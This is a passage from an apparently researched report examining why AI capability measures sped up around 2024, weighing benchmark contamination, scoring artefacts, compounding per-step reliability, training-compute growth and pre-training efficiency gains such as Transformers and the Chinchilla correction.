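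This is strong evidence that the models had seen some answers, but it doesn't show that contamination got worse around 2024. OpenAI did not say how many problems the models had memorised, and it didn't test any older models. The original fixes were already public when developers trained the models of 2023 and 2024, so those models' scores may be inflated too.

If contamination had caused the speed-up, scores would have risen faster on old public tests but not on new or private ones. But gains on the public SWE-bench Verified slowed while the ECI kept climbing, and scores rose quickly on FrontierMath, whose questions are mostly unpublished. In a table by Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 2% in October 2024 and GPT-5 scores 27% in August 2025. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its questions, so GPT-5's result is not ideal evidence. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached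 10% and xAI's Grok 4 12% in mid-2025, up from about 1% for the best models a year earlier. The 2025 olympiad problems were also new when models solved them.

New questions are much less useful for detecting training towards a test, because a model that has practised on thousands of contest problems should also do better in next year's contest. Progress on WeirdML V2, which developers have not focused on, did not speed up. This fits the view that directed training produced part of the acceleration on other benchmarks. If so, the models really did improve, but mainly at the kinds of problem they practised.

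### Sudden abilities and curved scales

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether a model's abilities can appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) described abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, at which scores rose steeply. If many abilities appeared this way, steady growth in compute could produce bursts of progress.

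Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has four digits and earns credit only if all four are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right, independently, rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 6% to 24% to 66%, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the scores improved smoothly. Over 92% of the seemingly sudden abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

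Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, but scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed at chance level on some tests until their prediction error fell below a threshold. This happened even when the scoring gave credit for being nearly right.

The ECI allows for such curves by giving each benchmark its own slope. Epoch AI estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML. At 15.5 points a year, that rise takes about ten months on ARC-AGI and over two years on WeirdML. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would think progress was much more sudden.

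The next table shows how much this correction matters. It uses an earlier edition of the ECI and Epoch AI's scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest-style mathematics problems.

| Stretch | Contest score at start and end | Percentage points per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1% to 7% | 5 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 7% to 73% | 134 | 22 |
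| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 73% to 91% | 28 | 14 |

Progress on the contest problems was 28 times as fast in the second half of 2024 as in the period before, and progress on the ECI was about 6.5 times as fast. Curved scores can't be the whole explanation, because the ECI corrects for them and even in 2025 it rose four times as fast as in the earlier period, which includes the stall.

However, the correction depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve, which is why a point near the top of the ECI scale counts as much as one near the bottom. Stretching parts of the scale could make progress look steady without changing any model's rank. Ho and colleagues chose their formula for its simplicity and acknowledged that methods of joining benchmarks remain largely untested. The main support for their scale is its close match with the logarithm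 of METR's time horizon, which also has a scaling problem.

### Small gains per step and long tasks

A long task has many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of this length:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If the chance of success on each step, p, rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without failure, n, rises from about 69 to about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long.

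Whether this also shortens the doubling time depends on how p improves. When p is close to 1, the achievable length n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. If developers halve the error rate every year, n doubles every year. Growth is then fast but does not accelerate, because the doubling time stays at one year.

Now suppose instead that p rises by half a percentage point every year.

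| Success per step | Steps at a 50% chance | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 97.0% | 23 | |
| 97.5% | 27 | 20% |
| 98.0% | 34 | 25% |
| 98.5% | 46 | 34% |
| 99.0% | 69 | 50% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 101% |

Here the gain per step never changes, but the achievable length grows by a larger percentage every year. Steady gains per step could therefore shorten the doubling time.

If that were the full explanation, the time horizon would have accelerated smoothly, with no particular change in 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 study did not rule this out. Scaling laws make the explanation less plausible, because they describe proportional falls in prediction error, which are closer to halving the error rate every year than to subtracting a fixed amount from it. But nobody has shown that errors per step follow the same law.

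Real steps are not independent either. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish longer tasks than the formula predicts. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of simple lookups and additions, along with all the information they needed. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors in later steps. Reasoning at length reduced this effect.

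Some steps are also much harder than others, and a model may be unable to do one of them however often it tries. METR's data suggest that these differences in difficulty matter a lot. If all steps were equally hard and independent, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but on METR's curve it is about 1.2 hours. The compounding formula shows how small gains can have large effects, but it is too simple to use for estimating how much of the speed-up those gains explain.

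### Uneven testing of old and new models

Some older models' scores may be too low because researchers tested them with worse prompts, weaker tools or less time to reason. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, notes that in February 2026 Epoch significantly upgraded the software it uses to run that test. Other older scores may be too high. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI uses developers' own reported scores for a set of older benchmarks, and developers may have chosen the results that made their models look best.

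Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on the contest problems in its ordinary setting and 78% with a large allowance for reasoning. Across all benchmarks, the allowance raises its ECI from 138.1 to 142.5. The difference is 3 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Those differences are too small to account for the speed-up. At the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, the record would have risen about 13 points between April 2024 and November 2025, but it rose 27. Better testing would have had to add the other 13 or 14 points. The record also kept rising by about 14 points a year until mid-2026. A one-time improvement in testing would have caused a single jump followed by the old pace, so test conditions would have had to keep improving quickly to explain the continued rise.

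The best check would be to retest old models with current prompts and tools. METR's new estimate for GPT-4 in January 2026 was lower than its old one, but METR had also changed the tasks, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. It is uncertain how well GPT-3 would do with current prompts and tools. A much better result would make progress before GPT-4 look slower.

### ChatGPT and public impressions

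Many people first noticed language models through ChatGPT, although the ECI dates GPT-3.5, the model family behind it, to eight months earlier. To people who had never used a language model, several years of progress seemed to happen at once.

Greater visibility can explain why AI seemed to speed up, but not why scores began rising faster. Visibility alone would have changed impressions in late 2022 without changing the measured pace. That pace did not increase until 2024, after a year in which public attention was high and the ECI record hardly moved.

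## Growth in training compute

Training compute is an obvious possible cause of the speed-up, because capability rises fairly reliably with compute and developers have greatly increased the amount they use. OpenAI probably used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it did to train GPT-2 four years earlier. But compute can explain a faster pace only if its own growth sped up.

### How researchers estimate training compute

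Developers often don't publish the amount, so researchers estimate it. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model processes in training. For each token, the network performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

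Otherwise, researchers can estimate it from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is close to the usual outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

For a closed model, at least one of these numbers is a guess. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a third-party estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which came out several months later. An eightfold error would change the apparent growth over two years by a factor of almost three per year. Growth measured between two models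 is therefore much less reliable than a trend fitted to many.

### What makes it grow

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that more chips account for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models and nearly half among the five largest. The estimates are similar whether the analysis starts in 2017, 2018 or 2019. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. The estimates leave out changes in utilisation, which appear to be small.

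The length of training runs has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but it cannot keep growing at that rate. A developer whose run would take more than about nine months does better to wait for improved chips and methods before starting. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027.

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Compute grew faster than cost because newer chips perform more operations per dollar.

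### Growth rates in the two periods

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11x a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined this growth, a 300,000-fold rise, with a 25-fold gain in efficiency to estimate that effective compute rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018.

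That growth rate did not last. The largest run in OpenAI's 2018 analysis was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017. Two and a half years later, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute, whereas growth of 11x a year would have meant several hundred times as much.

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues examined more systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that training compute grew about 4x a year from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI updated the work in 2024 and recommended a figure of 4–5x a year, both for notable models overall and for the largest models, language models and leading companies' models separately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

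The next table shows growth between landmark models, using rounded outside estimates for all but GPT-3.

| Stretch | Compute at start and end (FLOP) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ | 50x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ | 4x |

The figure for GPT-2 is especially rough, but the jump to GPT-3 was certainly large. OpenAI was bringing language models up to a scale that game-playing systems had already reached. Growth since GPT-3 has been fairly steady, and if anything a little slower after GPT-4. Some of Grok 4's compute went into RL, so pre-training compute grew less than the last row suggests.

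Sevilla and colleagues, however, identified a group of unusually large systems, beginning in late 2015, whose training compute doubled only about every ten months, or grew 2.3x a year. By that measure, the largest training runs of any kind did grow more slowly in 2017–2021 than they do now. But the group included game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which don't count toward the ECI or the time horizon. Both measures do cover language models, whose training compute grew fastest in 2019 and 2020.

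Data on training compute are scarce after 2024 (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*), and there are no good public estimates for the closed models of 2026. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. But a new leading model does not necessarily use more compute than the last, since OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

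The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The surge came at about the right time to affect models released in 2024 and 2025. But developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A surge in chip sales therefore need not lead to a surge in the size of those runs, and estimates of training compute don't show one.

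Training compute appears to fail the date test, since no published series shows its growth jumping in or shortly before 2024. A trend fitted to uncertain estimates could hide a small change, so it matters how large a change would be needed to explain the different rates of capability growth.

### How many points compute adds

In the capability equation, C = a + k ln(T × A), growth in training compute adds k × gT points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k at about 6.5 ECI points from the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute. With compute growing 5x a year, compute alone adds 6.5 × ln 5, or about 10.5 points a year.

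The value of 6.5 may be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line fitted across models includes some of the gains from better methods. But small recent models lower the slope, because they score well with little compute.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.168 avoids this problem because it comes from comparisons within model families. It is in units of their own scale, but some models have scores on both that scale and the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ by 0.84 units on the first and 20 points on the second, so 0.168 units converts to about 4 ECI points.

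That value may be too low. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that Meta trained the small and large Llama 3 models on the same data. Frontier developers have probably increased data along with model size, which makes better use of the extra compute.

The table shows what each value implies for the two ECI slopes, 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after.

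| | k = 6.5 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year from compute growing 5x a year | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Remainder before April 2024 | −2.2 | 1.9 |
| Remainder after April 2024 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Compute growth needed for compute alone to explain the speed-up | 15x a year | 30x a year |

With either value, steady growth in compute adds the same number of points a year before and after the break, so it explains none of the extra 7.2 points a year. To explain all of them, compute growth would have had to rise from 5x a year to 15x or 30x. After two years, training runs would have been 9 or 36 times as large as on the old trend, a difference that would be hard to miss even with scarce data.

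The data are consistent with a smaller rise in compute growth, from 4x to 5x a year. That would have added about 1.5 points a year to the ECI's growth with k at 6.5, or 0.9 with k at 4. This is between an eighth and a fifth of the speed-up.

Taken literally, the negative remainder in the first column means that models became less efficient before April 2024, but every estimate of efficiency shows the opposite. If efficiency also improved 3x a year, a common estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the expected pace would be 17.6 points a year with k at 6.5 and 10.8 with k at 4. The actual pace before April 2024 was slower than both. On these assumptions, the earlier period was unusually slow, and with k at 6.5, growth in compute and efficiency would be enough to explain even the later pace.

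This calculation can't establish which value is right. But it fits the stall in the ECI after GPT-4.

### The delay after GPT-4

The stall may have happened because developers couldn't yet train a much larger model. A new generation of chips is useful for a frontier run only when a developer has tens of thousands of the chips in one place. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Its successor, the H100, was about three times as fast and began shipping in late 2022. Replacing every A100 with an H100 would have increased compute only about threefold over the same training time. A tenfold increase also required more than three times as many chips, with new buildings and power supplies. Clusters of around 100,000 H100s began operating only in the second half of 2024, and a model trained on one could not come out until months later.

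On this view, training compute grew steadily on average, but the public saw the increases in steps, one with GPT-4 and the next in 2025. In between, developers mostly released models of roughly GPT-4's scale or smaller. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Training its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice the estimate for GPT-4. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a more than eightfold increase over those 16 months.

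The argument plausibly explains the stall, and therefore part of the measured speed-up. It explains the recovery less well, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all set records in 2024, before the largest new clusters could have produced a finished model.

When more compute became available, OpenAI used it to train GPT-4.5, its largest model to date, which it released in February 2025. Ho and colleagues' scores, converted to ECI points, put GPT-4.5 about 12 points above GPT-4, a gain of 6 points a year. The reasoning model o1, which was already out, scored 4 or 5 points higher than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5, released six months after GPT-4.5, scored about 13 points higher. The extra compute helped, but the leading models were improving mainly in some other way. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that gains increasingly come from post-training, although more compute in initial training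 still improves models.

### Why compute can explain the differences between models

Mertens and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Their data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most with weights that anyone can download. The data include each model's estimated training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

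They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The period term captures progress shared by all models released around the same time. The developer term captures a company's usual advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is how much better or worse a model is than predicted from its compute, date and developer.

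A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised them as much as 7.5 times more compute would have.

The frontier result compares the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicted, which subtracted 1.3. Compute is less dominant away from the frontier, and explains only 32% of the variation across all 809 models.

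The frontier comparison overstates the growth in compute, putting it at 5,000-fold in about 19 months. It starts with Llama 2 70B, which was not at the real frontier in July 2023. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and had used about 25 times as much compute. The comparison ends with GPT-4.5, whose compute estimate is very high. If OpenAI used no more compute for GPT-4.5 than xAI did for Grok 4, compute would contribute at most about 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, which is still most of the gain.

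Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any estimates from that third party. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the final model, and compute contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 gain implied by its score. This supports their conclusion that scale matters most, but the check is rough because the contributions they list for this comparison add up to 1.2 rather than 1.8.

Even if this result were perfect, it would not explain why the pace changed. Suppose compute adds 9 points in each of two years, while everything else adds 1 point in the first and 6 in the second. Compute accounts for 18 of the 25 points gained, or 72%, but for none of the difference between the two years.

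If each increase in compute had begun to yield more (a higher k), the study's estimate of β should have risen over time. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the uncertainty is larger than the change. The data also exclude reasoning models, which set most of the records after 2024, so the study cannot show whether returns rose for those models.

### Inputs that rise together

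Whitfill and colleagues connect compute to METR's time horizon. They start from the observation that both grew at roughly constant percentage rates from 2019 to 2025. To measure compute, they estimate OpenAI's total spending on training and experiments and convert it into operations.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves as developers run more experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the time horizon's. When the model also accounts for researchers' labour, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

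They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, a tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the same slope fitted both families well. However, they call the evidence limited. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and returns seemed to decline slightly for the largest models.

The model fits the long trend better than the recent one. In METR's newer figures, the time horizon has grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as it has since 2019 overall. If its exponential growth rate were still proportional to that of compute, compute would have had to grow about 35x a year instead of 5x. Nothing in the estimates of training compute suggests such a change, so either the relationship changed or something other than compute contributed.

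The long trend is weak evidence about causes. Any two quantities that grow by a steady percentage each year will be almost perfectly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6x a year, so it would correlate strongly with time horizons too. Comparing models within a family helps, because only compute varies much. But this shows the effect of compute only under one training recipe, and recipes also changed over time.

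Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and some methods improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of what researchers count as efficiency may therefore depend on compute. This is a reason not to dismiss compute as a cause of progress in general, but it makes compute a better explanation for the change in 2024 only if growth in compute for experiments sped up at about that time.

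Comparing which models and tasks sped up can help separate the effects of inputs that rise together. Larger training runs should improve nearly all skills, and developers can use them for ordinary models as well as reasoning models. In Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison, however, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others, and scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The WeirdML series is short, and developers may have reserved their largest runs for reasoning models. Still, a general surge in training compute should have produced a broader speed-up.

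## More efficient pre-training methods

Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after April 2024, so something else must account for most of the speed-up. Better training methods are an obvious candidate, but to explain all of the extra 7.2 ECI points a year, they would have had to improve very quickly. If efficiency had been growing 3x a year before April 2024, it would have had to grow about 9x a year afterwards with k at 6.5, or about 18x with k at 4.

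### How researchers measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to train old and new designs and compare how much compute they need to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) did this with image classifiers. It found that matching AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Retraining gives a clean comparison, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly use small models. They are also limited to published methods.

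A cheaper approach is to collect published results and separate the effect of time from the effect of scale statistically. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition in 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did it for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, in which prediction error L depends on the number of weights N and training tokens D, and added a term for time:

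L = u / (N × e^(gt))^m + v / (D × e^(ht))^n

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and u, v, m and n are constants. If g is 0.5, a model built one year later performs as if it had 1.65 times as many weights. The rate h works the same way for data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g + h) a year even if developers never train a larger model. The formula uses the same g and h for every year, so it gives an average pace and cannot show whether progress sped up.

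A third approach compares the compute of models that are equally capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA models to estimate k, which measures how much capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute. They then used k to work out b, the quality of the algorithms, for other models. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This figure also includes gains from post-training, because the benchmark scores come from finished models.

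The table converts the main estimates to growth per year. For Mertens and colleagues, it spreads their 7.5-fold shared gain over about 20 months.

| Estimate | Years | Performance held equal | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image classification | 1.7x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Image classification | 2.5x (1.4x–8x) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.7x (1.8x–6.4x) |
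| Mertens and colleagues | Early 2023 to late 2024 | MMLU-Pro | 3.4x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 6x (1x–50x) |

The first two ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The third runs from the lowest to the highest value in the separate intervals for three LLaMA families.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a rate of 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Because the paper is about whether AI systems could speed up AI research by themselves, Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the cost of running models. The cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2x a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli splits the other half equally among three estimates: the one by Erdil and Besiroglu; the one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues;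 and one derived from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). The last is only about 1.1x a year, because it leaves out gains that depend on the scale of training.

### Why the estimates disagree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three well-known figures that imply halving times of six to eight months: the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues; a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and an estimate of about 3x a year from the prices of open models. These figures concern different things, so their similarity is weak evidence that any of them is right.

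According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. For example, estimated efficiency growth depends on the value of k. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a k of 0.20 and efficiency growth of 4x a year using the LLaMA 2 models, but 0.12 and 20x using the LLaMA 3.1 models. A lower k means extra compute helped less, so better methods must have helped more. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

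Estimates also depend on whether they track the best models or the models that reach an older standard with the least compute. The first model to reach a level of performance usually needs much more compute than later ones. Mertens and colleagues examined a low score on MMLU-Pro, 15% after adjusting for guessing, which a model from a major developer had passed by January 2023. Within about two years, major developers could reach it with 50 times less compute, an improvement of about 7x a year. Including smaller developers makes the reduction almost 8,000-fold. Some of this catch-up may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which is possible only once the larger model exists. The rate of catch-up is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the frontier moves.

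It is also hard to separate the effects of better methods and more compute in statistical estimates, because developers with the most compute often have the best methods too. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note in which Whitfill found that correcting for this might make estimates of algorithmic progress ten times smaller.

### Small gains from most new components

The rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

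Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) by 1.17, and newer schedules for the size of weight adjustments by less than 1.05. A better procedure for adjusting the weights and changes that keep signals in the network at a stable size each cut it by a factor of about 1.9.

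The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the newer components predicted a 3.4-fold improvement in efficiency, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the difference was only about 1.3-fold. They attribute this to old components working badly in a model designed around newer ones, so that reverting one component at a time exaggerates its contribution. Multiplying the savings reported in separate papers probably exaggerates progress in the same way.

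Gundlach and colleagues estimated that a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, improves pre-training efficiency by at most a factor of two. They based this estimate on other studies and did not retrain such models themselves.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before the Transformer, many leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of what it has read at each step. If a name appeared 200 tokens ago, the network can use it only if the summary still contains it after 200 updates. A Transformer can use attention to look back at the name directly. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. Processing tokens in parallel shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so estimates based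 on FLOP leave this advantage out.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same collection of web text. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 26 times as much. The researchers described the results with curves of this form:

avoidable error = constant / compute^s

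Text can't be predicted perfectly, so avoidable error means the prediction error above the lowest achievable level. The exponent s, which determines how quickly avoidable error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the avoidable error therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer, which is 2^(1/0.093), and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the newer components barely changed the exponent.

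Setting the two curves equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute T. The Transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to T^0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. At the compute level the researchers use for 2023, it reaches a factor of 352. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had 29 million weights and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many.

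### The Chinchilla correction

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published by OpenAI in January 2020, recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight.

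In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that weights and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute, with roughly 20 training tokens per weight. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion weights and much less training data. Later studies traced the error in OpenAI's recommendation to several causes, including the company's use of small models and the way it counted their weights.

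Gundlach and colleagues used the scaling-law formulas, without new training runs, to calculate a 3.7-fold gain at their 2023 compute level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a gain of two to four times for the frontier models of their time. This gain also depends on scale, because the two recommendations perform similarly at the sizes OpenAI tested and differ more in larger training runs.

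Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and Chinchilla together account for a factor of about 1,300, and everything else for a factor of about 2.6. The total is very uncertain, and ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is changed by a quarter in either direction. The researchers suggest that better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small inventions could explain why their total is below 22,000-fold.

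### When growth in compute looks like better methods

If developers switched to Transformers and then invented nothing else, but increased training compute 5x a year, their models would become 5^0.39, or 1.9, times as efficient every year compared with an LSTM trained to the same performance, but no more efficient compared with an earlier Transformer design. A researcher who used the LSTM as the reference would report steady algorithmic progress even though only compute had changed.

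The capability equation, C = a + k ln(T × A), treats compute and efficiency as separate. If efficiency depends on scale, one can write A = B × T^γ, where B covers the gains that are the same at every scale. The equation then becomes:

C = a + k ln B + k(1 + γ) ln T

A scale-dependent method therefore increases the return on compute from k to k(1 + γ). For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, γ is about 0.39, so the same increase in compute produces a capability gain about 39% larger than before. An ordinary improvement adds points once, while a scale-dependent one adds extra points every year as long as compute grows, so it could produce a lasting acceleration even if compute grows at a constant rate.

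But the k values of 4 and 6.5 come from Transformers and already include this benefit. For a scale-dependent method to explain the break in 2024, developers would have had to adopt another one at about that time. With compute growing 5x a year, the new method would need a γ of 0.7 if k is 6.5, or 1.1 if k is 4, to supply the extra 7.2 points. That is roughly two to three times the effect of replacing the LSTM.

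Published experiments show no sign of such a method. Gundlach and colleagues found that the newer components they tested barely changed the slope, and they report that studies of Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting weights, also found little change. Historical data are less helpful because the scaling law fitted by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues predicted held-out results about as well whether or not its exponents were allowed to change.

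### Whether the dates match

The Transformer appeared in 2017 and the Chinchilla correction to scaling laws in 2022, so neither coincides with a break in the growth rate in April 2024.

The Chinchilla correction may still have affected how large the break looks. A two- to fourfold efficiency gain adds 3 to 9 ECI points, depending on k, but developers could make this gain only once. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it applied the correction to GPT-4. If it did, the correction could explain some of the rapid progress up to March 2023, and the lack of a similar gain the following year could have contributed to the stall. This would make the pace after 2024 look faster by comparison, but it would not explain what caused that pace.

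The spread of mixture-of-experts models fits the date better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which set a record in May 2024, uses this design. But the idea was not new, since GLaM, which led the extended ECI in December 2021, uses it too. A twofold efficiency gain would also add only a one-time 3 to 4.5 points, whereas the speed-up added about 7 points every year.

Larger changes to pre-training may have come later. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022–2024 as mostly a time of scaling up. It also cites signs that better algorithms were starting to contribute more by August 2025, including DeepSeek's redesigned attention mechanism and the growing use of the Muon optimizer. This is one person's judgment, but it puts the change more than a year after the break.

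### Efficiency after 2022

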